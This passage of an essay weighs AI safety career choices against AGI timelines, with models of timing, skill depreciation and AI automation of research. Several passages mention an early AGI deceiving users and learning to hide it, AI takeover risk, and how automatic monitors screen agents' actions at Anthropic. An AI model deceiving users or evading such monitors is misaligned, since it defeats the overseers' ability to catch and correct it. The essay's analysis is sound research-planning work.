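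Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about short timelines than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world would be least ready if AI arrived early. He is less sure this applies to people who already work on AI risk. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and suspects this community may have gone past hedging and started betting on short timelines. He can't confirm this because nobody has a full view of what everyone is doing.

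If AGI turns out to be far away, people can still do some of the work for long timelines later, such as writing a policy paper. That is one argument for concentrating on early dates anyway, since work for short timelines has to happen now. But it fails for work that takes many years in sequence, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. About ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help. If Dafoe had waited until the need was obvious, few of them would have been ready. Other founders presumably spent a decade on fields that never grew.

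Ord's experience with books is closer to an ordinary career decision. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, he thought there was no time to write another, because a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He now finds that argument weaker, since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. People who prepare for the 2030s should also rely less on the details of today's world. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, and public opinion about regulation may have changed completely.

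A newcomer's choice could depend on how many people are already preparing for each timeline. As a simple model, suppose 100 people share the graduate's probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent for short, medium and long timelines. Suppose also that the stakes are equal on each timeline, and that doubling the number of people preparing for one halves what an extra person contributes. The best division is then 40, 40 and 20 people. If the actual division is 60, 30 and 10, a newcomer adds three times as much by preparing for long timelines as for short ones, even though she considers them half as likely. 80,000 Hours used the same reasoning in 2014, when it said that a member of a group that saves too much should spend.

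Nobody has counted the 60, 30 and 10. If someone published a count, a hundred newcomers might respond to it in the same month and overshoot. Without one, people with similar forecasts and training will do similar calculations and choose the same plan. Kidd asks his readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his method. One commenter expected that more people would then do PhDs. In the commenter's view, the field would produce less research in the meantime and give other machine learning researchers less to engage with, although the papers from those PhDs might attract more academics.

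Todd suggests dividing people between short and long timelines by career stage. This needs no central planner, since each person can judge how much they already have to offer. Dividing people by their own forecasts would match them less well to what they can do. A 19-year-old who expects AGI in 2028 would take on urgent work, while a senior official who expects it in 2045 would prepare for later, and both would be in the wrong place. But if most newcomers are young, dividing by career stage would send nearly all of them into long preparation and leave the urgent jobs to a small number of established people.

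Funders and training programmes can correct some of this, because they see many applicants and can offer more places or money where too few people are applying. The graduate can ask them which posts they struggle to fill now and which they expect to struggle to fill in five years. Their answers shouldn't outweigh a large difference in score between her plans, but the fellowship scored 6.6 in her table and the two years of engineering 6.4, so she could reasonably use the answers to choose between those two.

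## Whether a year of work is worth more now or later

The calculations so far value every year of work before the deadline equally. If companies automate AI R&D in 2032, a year of safety work in 2027 counts the same as one in 2031. Todd objected to this in a March 2023 comment on Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, estimating that an extra year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years, other things equal.

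A factor that large would change most of the graduate's sums. Suppose the value of a year's work falls at a steady rate, *s*. The fall acts like an addition to the hazard rate, and a detour breaks even when

1 + g = e^((h + s)d)

The table uses a hazard of 0.1. A negative *s* means that work gains value over time.

| s | Value of a year's work in ten years, compared with now | Required multiple, one-year detour | Required multiple, five-year detour |
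|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 165% | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.35 | 4.48 |

Todd's range corresponds to an *s* between 0.11 and 0.23. A five-year PhD would then have to multiply her impact by 2.9 to 5.2, instead of 1.65.

### A growing field

Todd's estimate starts from the growth of the AI safety community. He thought it was probably growing by at least 40 percent a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10 to 20 percent when the danger arrived. People who recruit and train others do more good the earlier they start, because their recruits go on to recruit more people. At 15 percent growth, the same recruiting is worth about 15 percent more if it is done a year earlier.

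Todd's arithmetic is correct. Ten years of growth at 10 percent multiplies a community by 2.6, and ten years at 20 percent by 6.2. If growth began at 40 percent and slowed steadily to 10 percent, the factor would be about 9. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year, which gives factors of 2.6 to 9.3 over a decade, almost exactly his range. Staff numbers at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40 percent a year, although the number of technical researchers only doubled.

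However, the factor applies only to work that makes the field grow, and only if existing members cause the growth. Many people become interested in AI safety because of something in the news. If such outside events account for half of a 20 percent growth rate, recruiting now is worth 2.6 times as much as recruiting in ten years, rather than 6.2 times.

Ordinary research doesn't compound in this way. Imagine a field of 100 researchers that grows by 20 percent a year until a deadline in ten years. Its researchers will have done about 2,600 person-years of work by then, and a year of work by the graduate adds one person-year to that total whether she does it at the start or the end. The field's growth gives her no reason to hurry unless other people build on her results.

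It does give her a reason to care more about early deadlines. With a three-year deadline, the same field would have done only about 360 person-years of work. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, a year of her work counts about seven times as much with a three-year deadline as with a ten-year one.

Todd made a similar point about neglect. He suggested that if short timelines (under ten years), medium timelines and long timelines seem equally likely, the best division of people among them might be something like 70, 15 and 15 percent. In a simple model where doubling the number of people halves what an extra person contributes, this split is right only if the same effort achieves nearly five times as much on short timelines as on either of the others. Todd didn't derive the split, and he said the effects were hard to estimate. He still wanted some people to build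 long-term career capital, though fewer than usual.

### Research that has to happen in order

For research itself, Todd relied on serial dependence, meaning that some steps can't begin until others are complete. So ten people working for ten years will achieve far more than a hundred people working for one year, though both groups put in a hundred person-years.

Steven Byrnes gives a fuller version of this argument in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. He defines endgame safety as work that researchers leave until just before, or even after, people are running AGI algorithms that could get out of control. He accepts that some work has to wait, since nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before that code exists. But he rejects the idea that, because researchers will know more at the end, they should save their effort until then.

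Researchers in the endgame will be short of time, since a less careful developer may deploy AGI if they don't. Hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times as fast. New concepts seem to take years to work out and even longer to be widely accepted, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Engineers also need time to build and debug any supporting tools. Someone who can watch an early AGI system deceive its users may not know how to prevent it, and a hurried fix might only teach the system to hide the deception better. If the solution is a different design, it will probably be too late to start again.

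Another of his points supports training as much as research. An organisation can't hire large numbers of people quickly without accepting weaker candidates or spending months teaching them, so people who study the subject beforehand make a larger final effort possible. A graduate who spends next year learning about AI safety is therefore doing some of what Byrnes recommends, even if she publishes nothing.

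Two comments under his post suggest limits to the argument. One commenter agreed that progress depends on a sequence of insights, but noted that safety research also needs AI systems to study. If machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level for fifty years, safety researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn. Another imagined AI systems doing so much research that more was done in the year before AGI than in all of earlier history. Human work done years earlier would then matter less, provided the systems could produce the new ideas that safety needs. The commenter wasn't confident that they could, because working out how to prevent deception may require extremely capable models.

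### Working close to the deadline

Lawsen replied to Todd the next day. He agreed that a fuller model should include field growth, but said he had also left out several considerations that favour later work. He argued that people who work just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like, and that research leads may become more effective as the field grows, because most newcomers have been junior people who need direction. He also raised his point that a PhD replaces a person's most junior years. Todd conceded that he should have mentioned the reasons work can become more valuable closer to AGI.

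The junior years matter because Todd compared equal amounts of labour, but the graduate will be much better at her job in ten years. If she were four times as productive then, and a given amount of work were worth a third as much as now, she would achieve a third more in a year then than in a year now. If the work were worth only a tenth as much, the top of Todd's range, she would achieve less than half as much. A PhD would therefore reduce her impact by less than his factor of 3 to 10 suggests, though the loss might still be large.

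Lawsen's point about research leads applies to her only if she becomes one before the deadline. Five years in the field might make her a research lead as quickly as a doctorate, and would let her start supervising junior researchers sooner.

Some people in the field go further and argue that most of a person's impact will come in a final, intense period, so newcomers should concentrate on building their skills quickly, even in an ordinary AI job. The policy writer's few critical moments are a version of this idea. In technical work, better AI systems make an hour of human work more productive by giving researchers something realistic to test their methods on. The same systems then start doing the work themselves, which makes the hour less important. The value of human work would therefore rise and later fall, though the fall might come quite late because companies would need people to supervise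 AI researchers they didn't yet trust.

Critics doubt that the leading companies will have time to study an early AGI system in detail, so somebody has to develop the tools in advance. They also expect companies to hire less as AGI gets closer, since a newcomer who takes a year to train is a poor investment if AI systems may do the job by then. I think this second objection matters most for a beginner, because even if the last year is the most valuable, she may need to join an organisation well before it to be working there when it comes.

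Being able to change plans matters too, but Lawsen wasn't sure which choice this favored. Leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, so she could start the degree and drop out if her timelines shortened. But if they shortened because AGI had arrived, leaving wouldn't help. If AGI turned out to be further away, she would still have time to adjust, which is a reason to act as if timelines are short.

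Byrnes wrote that the endgame might already have begun, though he doubted it. This autumn's forecasts make that much more plausible. If a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive during 2027, the late years that Lawsen valued are the next few, and even someone who wants to work close to the deadline should be looking for a job now.

### Ord's five effects

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described five effects that make the same work more or less valuable depending on when people do it.

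| Effect | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later work | A distant threat is hard to make out, so early effort may go to the wrong problem |
| Course setting | Earlier work | A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens |
| Self-improvement | Earlier work | A person has more years in which to use a new ability |
| Growth | Earlier work | Money and recruits can produce more money and recruits |
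| Serial depth | Earlier work | Some projects consist of stages that must follow one another |

Ord's example of nearsightedness is someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk was more urgent, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought an hour spent on growth or on setting a better course might be worth ten times as much early on as later. He therefore wanted people to spend the following decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and choosing priorities, and leave most research on specific risks until after that.

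Ord's point about self-improvement is the most relevant to the graduate, because his example is a university degree. A degree is best taken early in a career, when there is more time to use the skills. Ord also includes informal training, better time management and political influence, but he counts only lasting improvements that need little upkeep, so a skill that AI systems will soon make redundant wouldn't qualify.

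This argument is a reason for the graduate to study first if she is going to both study and work, but it doesn't settle whether she should study at all. In 2014 that question hardly mattered. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among leading researchers. That left some 25 to 35 years, at least twenty of which would have remained after a five-year degree. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so if she finished a PhD in 2032 she would have about six years to use it, and on the shortest forecasts she might have none.

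Nearsightedness also affects choices about training. A doctorate on one method of examining AI systems commits her for years to a guess that the method will matter. Ord expected money, influence and other general-purpose resources to keep their value better, since people can direct them to whatever the last steps turn out to require. This gives her a reason to choose a broad skill over a narrow one if she expects to use it in ten years. A narrow skill is safer if she expects to use it in two, because she can see fairly well what employers need.

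Serial depth was the effect he was least sure of. Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and deep research may also have to be done in sequence, but the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. If research is similar, most of it has to start now to meet a 2028 deadline, but not a 2038 one.

Ord expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, first to favor building the movement or setting its direction, then accumulating flexible resources, and finally specialist technical work. If the deadline is only a few years away, the time for specialist work has come much earlier than he expected.

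### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) answered Ord by adding uncertainty about the deadline. He argued that only people working now can prepare for AI that comes early, while many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that comes late. Early scenarios will also receive less work in total, so extra work on them is worth more.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. In his *direct-work model*, effort today has no effect on how much other people do later. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, so he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One extra unit is then worth less in proportion to the total, which gives

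value of early-AI work / value of late-AI work = (chance of early AI / chance of late AI) × (relevance of work on early AI / relevance of work on late AI) × (total effort if AI is late / total effort if AI is early)

The relevance terms account for nearsightedness, meaning that people can see more clearly what will help if AI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI, even though they considered early AI less than a quarter as likely.

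In his *growth model*, work attracts more work. If someone raises the total effort so far by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher until the deadline, and the benefit is the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, because a unit of effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. His colleagues' median answer was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so in this model early-AI work is worth about two-thirds as much as late-AI work.

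Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early AI, and that work for late AI is useful mainly when it attracts more work. In the direct-work model, the ratio ranges from 0.12 using everyone's lowest estimates to 153 using everyone's highest. He also warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

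His early scenario ran to 2035, so it includes most of the dates that now worry career planners. If early and late AI were equally likely and his colleagues' other answers still held, both models would favour early-AI work, by factors of 15 and 3. But those answers are out of date because far more people prepare for early AI now than in 2015. The advantages must therefore be smaller today, though nobody has updated the estimates.

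### Forethought's estimates

Forethought tried to measure leverage directly in January 2026. Its researchers compared three dates for full automation of AI R&D, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and set aside how likely each one is. Unlike the earlier models, their comparison took into account that preventing AI takeover is worth more if people would then use the future well, and that the chance of this may depend on when AI arrives.

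The leverage of work to prevent a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that value, two researchers each guessed the chance of clearing each of four hurdles for each date, then multiplied the four chances. Each cell in the table gives one researcher's estimate, then the other's.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
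| Fewer than 20 people don't gain control of nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

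The two researchers disagree by a factor of about four on how good the future will be if automation happens in 2035, but both rate it higher than if it happens in 2027, by 29 and 54 percent. Forethought's figure of 30 to 50 percent comes from these estimates. Early automation scores lower mainly because a fast, sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Late automation scores lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, may have more influence. The first researcher's result for 2045 looks like a slip, since the figures multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it would cut 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent.

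A person therefore has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they can reduce the risk of a takeover by 30 to 50 percent more than on the 2035 one, for example by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points instead of one. Forethought thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately meet this condition, because they are scarce, governments and other institutions have done little so far, and people who worry about AI safety have close contacts with the companies now leading AI development. Money is harder to use at short notice, so funders have more leverage on longer timelines.

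Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI R&D is fully automated in two to ten years. Within that range, it favours direct work for shorter timelines and funding for longer ones. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, should probably focus on timelines of more than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if timelines are that long.

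The 30 to 50 percent figure is sensitive to the estimates behind it. If the first researcher had put the last hurdle for 2027 at 65 percent instead of 50, the advantage of 2035 would have nearly disappeared. The researchers say they could have put the short timeline ahead if they had made the estimates on another day, and they consider the method more important than the numbers. If 2027 came out ahead, the case for experienced people to work on short timelines would be even stronger.

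Even Ord, who wants more work aimed at long timelines, agreed in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

### If she can't do direct work yet

Forethought's conclusion about direct work applies to people who can already do it. A newcomer is more like a funder, because she has little to contribute now and may have much more later. Suppose the graduate could reduce risk by one unit if automation came at the end of 2027 and by four units if it came in 2035. Allowing for the better future in the 2035 case, she has 5.2 to 6 times as much leverage there, so she should aim at 2027 only if she thinks it more than five or six times as likely. An experienced researcher might manage three units in 2027 but only one and a half in 2035, because other people will have filled the gaps. If the two dates are equally likely, he or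 she should aim at 2027.

She could aim at 2035 without doing a PhD. A fellowship and several years on the job might get her to the four units just as well, and she would do useful work along the way. When Forethought published the note, its range of two to ten years meant about 2028 to 2036. A doctorate that ended in 2032 would miss the first half of that range, when direct work has the most leverage, while two years of training would miss very little.

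She may also be able to do some direct work sooner than she thinks. Helping run a training programme takes less research experience than working on a safety team, and the compounding growth Todd describes applies fully to it. But the trainees have to become useful before the deadline, and Forethought considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035. A programme for experienced engineers who need three months to change fields would have time to produce results in either case.

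## Which skills keep their value as AI automates work

The calculations so far assume that what the graduate gains from a detour keeps its value until the deadline, but it may not. If she spends two years becoming an excellent programmer and AI systems match her a year later, she will still have time to work but little of the advantage she trained for. *Skill depreciation* is the rate at which a skill loses value because AI systems start to do the same work.

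### Adding a fading gain to the calculation

As before, a detour takes *d* years out of a horizon of *H* years. Suppose it raises her yearly impact by *g* at first, and this gain then fades at a rate of δ a year, so that after *t* years of work it is worth g × e^(−δt). Over the H − d years that remain, the gain adds up to

g × (1 − e^(−δ(H − d))) / δ

years of ordinary work. The detour breaks even when that total equals the *d* years she gave up:

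g = δd / (1 − e^(−δ(H − d)))

When δ is close to zero, this reduces to the earlier rule, d / (H − d). The gain halves in about seven years when δ is 0.1 and in a little over two years when δ is 0.3.

| Horizon (H) | Detour (d) | Initial gain needed, no fading | At δ = 0.1 | At δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 100% | 127% | 193% |
| 25 years | 1 year | 4% | 11% | 30% |
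| 25 years | 5 years | 25% | 58% | 150% |

At a δ of 0.3, the one-year course on a five-year horizon needs an initial gain of 43 percent, and the five-year PhD on a 25-year horizon needs 150 percent. Without fading, both needed 25 percent. The long horizon no longer helps much, because most of the gain has gone before the later years. However long she works, the gain is never worth more than about 3.3 years at its initial size, so each year of training needs an initial gain of at least 30 percent.

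In the formula, the skill starts losing value on the day she finishes training. If AI systems improve while she studies, it also loses value during the training. At a δ of 0.3, the skill loses 26 percent of its current value in one year and 78 percent in five, so she should estimate what it will be worth when she graduates.

If the deadline is uncertain and the hazard rate *h* is constant, fading multiplies the required gain by 1 + δ/h. With a hazard of 0.1 and a δ of 0.3, the required gain quadruples, from 11 to 42 percent for a one-year detour and from 65 to 259 percent for a five-year PhD. With a hazard of 0.2 and the same δ, the factor is only 2.5, so people who expect more time have to adjust their estimates more.

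The graduate has to estimate δ herself, which is easier for separate tasks than for a whole profession. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried AI systems on pieces of his own work and forecast when they would be able to do each one. When he asked an AI system to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, it transferred only part of the article and made serious mistakes with the footnotes. He gave a 10 percent chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, and 50 percent by mid-2028. If the graduate thinks a skill will lose half its advantage in *n* years, δ is about 0.69/*n*.

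Most training teaches several skills, which lose value at different rates. Suppose a one-year course initially raises someone's impact by 60 percent. Faster coding accounts for 40 percentage points, which fade exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year, and better judgement about experiments accounts for the other 20, which don't fade. Over the next four years, the faster coding adds about as much impact as 0.7 years of work without the training. The better judgement adds 0.8 years, even though its initial gain was half as large. Together they add about 1.5 years, half a year more than the course took.

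### Why demand for a job can rise before it falls

AI can take over some of a job's tasks without making the job less valuable. If a machine does one task, each worker gets more done, and the remaining tasks limit how much the organisation can produce. Employers may then want more workers. Demand for workers falls only when machines take over most of the remaining tasks, or when nobody wants the extra output.

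Todd's favourite example, from 80,000 Hours' 2025 article *How not to lose your job to AI*, is the bank teller. Cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, and the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Teller employment rose for two decades, peaked in 2008 and then declined, probably because customers moved to online banking.

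He told Qureshi that cash machines had halved the staff per branch, though his own figures show a fall of 38 percent. For total employment to hold steady, the number of branches had to grow by about 62 percent, and banks may have opened them for reasons other than the machines. The case shows that tellers' jobs survived heavy automation for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that the machines created jobs.

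Todd's more recent example is radiologists. Their number in the US rose from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023, according to figures 80,000 Hours cites, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. He argues this is because reading images takes only about a third of their time. That figure comes from a 2013 study that followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver for a month and found that they spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI made the reading twice as fast, a radiologist would get through about 22 percent more work, and even instant reading would raise that to only 57 percent.

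The employment count stops in May 2023, so it doesn't cover the newest systems. In 2025, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places. This suggests that hospitals still expect to need radiologists, though the trainees won't finish for years.

Higher productivity leads to more hiring only if people want the extra output. In the interview, Todd imagined a marketer who costs $50,000 a year but brings in only $30,000, so nobody hires her. If AI helps her bring in $60,000, she becomes worth hiring. But someone who files one tax return a year won't file more just because filing gets cheaper. The need for AI safety work is far from met, but the organisations doing it mostly depend on grants. A fixed grant covers the same number of salaries however productive the staff are, so better tools won't create posts unless funders give more.

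Epoch AI has modelled the same rise and fall for the whole economy. In one run of its model, AI can do 10 percent of all economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Average wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. Nobody can test these assumptions yet, and the difference between 99 and 100 percent is far too small to forecast. A more informative result is that wages in the model peak several years after AI can do every task, because putting it to use takes time.

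AI safety researchers' skills could lose their value while wages elsewhere are still rising sharply. 80,000 Hours expects computing power to be scarce at first, so companies would use their best AI systems for the most valuable work, including research and development.

### Todd's four tests

Todd looks for skills that are valuable today and pass at least two of four tests. The table lists the tests, with examples from his article and the career guide.

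| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI will struggle to do it | Building an organisation, where success takes years to judge | Translation, routine analysis |
| Its value rises as people use more AI | Specifying and checking AI systems' work, computer security | Tailoring bespoke suits |
| People would use far more of the product if it were cheaper | Healthcare, research | Annual tax returns |
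| Other people can't learn it quickly | Electrical work in data centres | Serving in a restaurant |

Todd wants more than one test because a skill can be hard to automate without becoming much more valuable. AI can't easily replicate a tailor's work on a Neapolitan suit, so that skill should hold its value. But better AI doesn't increase the need for tailors, so the skill's value won't grow much faster than incomes in general.

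He gives a similar reply to people who tell students to retrain as plumbers. Robots will take a long time to do plumbing, but plumbers now earn less than the white-collar workers these students could become. Even if plumbers' wages rise and white-collar wages fall, plumbers may not earn more for many years. Plumbing also does poorly on his other tests. He would prefer that a student who could go into consulting look for white-collar work that depends on management, social skill or messy judgement. He thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade only for someone already undecided between college and a trade.

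Some trades do well on several tests. Union electricians in Northern Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn $59.50 an hour, 37 percent more than the union's national average. But plumbing and wiring don't reduce risks from AI, so pay is the wrong measure for the graduate unless she plans to donate or needs savings.

The record of predictions about which skills will resist automation is a reason for caution. A widely cited 2017 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named social intelligence and creativity among the skills least open to automation, but people now use AI for therapy and poetry. 80,000 Hours did better when it recommended coding about ten years ago, as US employment of software developers grew by about 53 percent between 2015 and 2024. 80,000 Hours now calls the outlook for coding uncertain, so its advice held for about a decade, which was long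 enough to benefit people who learned quickly.

The test of whether others can learn a skill quickly also conflicts with the depreciation formula, because skills that take others a long time to learn usually take the person choosing them a long time too. Todd argues that true expertise will be among the last things AI replaces, but that the standard for it keeps rising. He recommends pursuing expertise only to people who can reach the front of a field fast enough and stay there. He also thinks a month or two spent learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, while years spent on it may be worth less.

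### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence about AI safety work comes from the companies building AI, since safety researchers use many of the same methods. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing a broken training run, and used Claude to rate how much of each one AI did every month.

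The ratings use an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full automation). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as Claude doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, Claude does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person approves the result. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5.

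Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time. The levels are evidently hard to tell apart, and only one level separates AI collaborating from AI leading. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is stronger evidence than the 26 percent, because a rater's leniency would not distort the trend if it stayed the same every month.

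Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is more detailed, covering over sixty tasks in six categories. On Epoch's ratings, AI already leads in writing code, reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, decide what to release and divide up the computing power. The ratings are best guesses by Epoch's staff, but the order of automation fits what researchers expected two years earlier. In interviews for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), they said engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

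One result suggests that "research taste", the ability to pick good problems and spot dead ends, may not be safe from automation. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in research sessions with the choice a person had made. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year, but researchers probably learn to make the large decisions by making many small ones, and AI now competes with them on the small ones.

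METR's *task horizon* is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Todd's 2025 article put it at about one hour for software engineering. By April 2026 it had reached roughly 17 hours, although METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16. Todd judges whether AI will struggle with a skill partly by how long the work takes, and that boundary rose to about two working days in under a year.

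Those figures require success only half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 percent. A person who can tell whether the system has succeeded is therefore still very useful on long tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, share Naam's doubt that benchmarks reflect real work.

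METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic found that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

None of this establishes how quickly AI will take over safety research, though one figure gives a weak hint. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, but 12 percent of the part used by AI systems doing research themselves. That week's data therefore show no sign that AI agents avoided safety work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, judged the evidence on automated AI research too thin for forecasting. A planner who needs a δ for research engineering might reasonably try both 0.3 and 0.6 and see whether her decision changes.

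### Jobs for beginners

Most of the tasks on the automated side of Epoch's list used to go to junior staff. So did the work of reproducing published results, a common way for newcomers to learn a field and prove themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems must reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

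Hiring in software engineering shows some signs of the same change. 80,000 Hours reports in its 2026 guide that companies seem to be hiring fewer of the most junior engineers, while senior employment and average wages have risen. Its 2025 article describes a possible next stage, in which AI takes over entry-level office jobs first and organisations end up with more managers than juniors. The writer Luke Drago calls this "pyramid replacement".

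People disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. In 2025, Todd attributed most of the weak market for developers to the economy. Companies hired heavily in 2022, then cut back as interest rates rose, and many other white-collar jobs followed a similar pattern. He had heard only anecdotes of firms cutting entry-level jobs because of AI. He also thought managers might be hiring fewer developers because they expected AI to improve, which would reduce junior jobs before AI could do them.

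A gap between junior and senior hiring fits the AI explanation better than a slump at all levels would, but it isn't proof, because firms often stop hiring beginners first when money is short. The cause affects how long the graduate's problem will last. If interest rates are responsible, entry-level jobs should return when conditions improve, and studying for a year or two while she waits would be sensible. If AI is responsible, the jobs may be scarcer by the time she finishes.

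Employers still need senior people, and somebody has to train them, so Todd expects some consultancies to keep hiring juniors. A safety organisation has the same incentive only if it thinks it will still need human staff once its trainees are skilled.

Todd advises beginners to skip the routine stage where they can, for example by joining a small, growing organisation, working directly under a good manager, supervising a contractor, or running their own project with AI tools. These routes best suit confident people with some savings, and Todd gives no figures on how often they succeed.

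### Directing AI agents

AI systems replace some skills, but 80,000 Hours expects in its AGI primer that they will also give people far more leverage, because each person will be able to direct "hundreds of digital workers". The skills needed to direct them include choosing problems, writing clear specifications, knowing a model's weaknesses, and catching its errors. Todd thinks people who manage staff well also tend to manage AI systems well.

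Expertise may also help more directly, by getting people more advanced answers from AI than beginners get. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input, though this may just be because experts ask harder questions.

If AI makes everyone's work more productive each year, later years count for more, which strengthens the case for preparing first. For example, if productivity grows 20 percent a year, someone with a five-year horizon who spends the first year preparing needs to become 16 percent more productive to make up for the lost year, compared with 25 percent if productivity stays flat.

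However, in the previous section's models, an extra unit of work loses value in proportion to the total, so the value of her work also depends on how much everyone else produces. If AI doubles every safety researcher's output, including hers, her contribution is worth the same as before. She gains only if she uses the agents better than other people do. That advantage works like a negative δ, because her skill becomes more valuable over time. If it grew by about 10 percent a year, a two-year detour on a ten-year horizon would need an initial gain of 16 percent instead of 25.

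Such an advantage may not last, because companies have a strong reason to automate whatever slows them down. For example, human code review became the limiting step at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Todd said in May that engineers who review AI-generated code were busier and more valuable than ever. In June, Epoch rated code review as a task that AI already leads. The sources may mean different kinds of review, but a skill can evidently be scarce while it is being automated.

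AI systems also do most of the reading involved in supervising agents, though this oversight still creates some work for people. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automatic monitors check every action before it happens, and people review the roughly one in 47,000 that the monitors block. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which left over 21,000 cases for people to review. A separate monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only around 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

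People also overestimate how much the agents help them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models were improving at only about twice the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

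The true gain from directing agents is therefore probably large for some tasks and modest overall. It also depends on the employer. An Anthropic employee has the strongest models and a lot of computing power, while someone at a small nonprofit pays for both out of a grant. Before counting on this gain, the graduate should find out which models and how much computing power each employer would give her.

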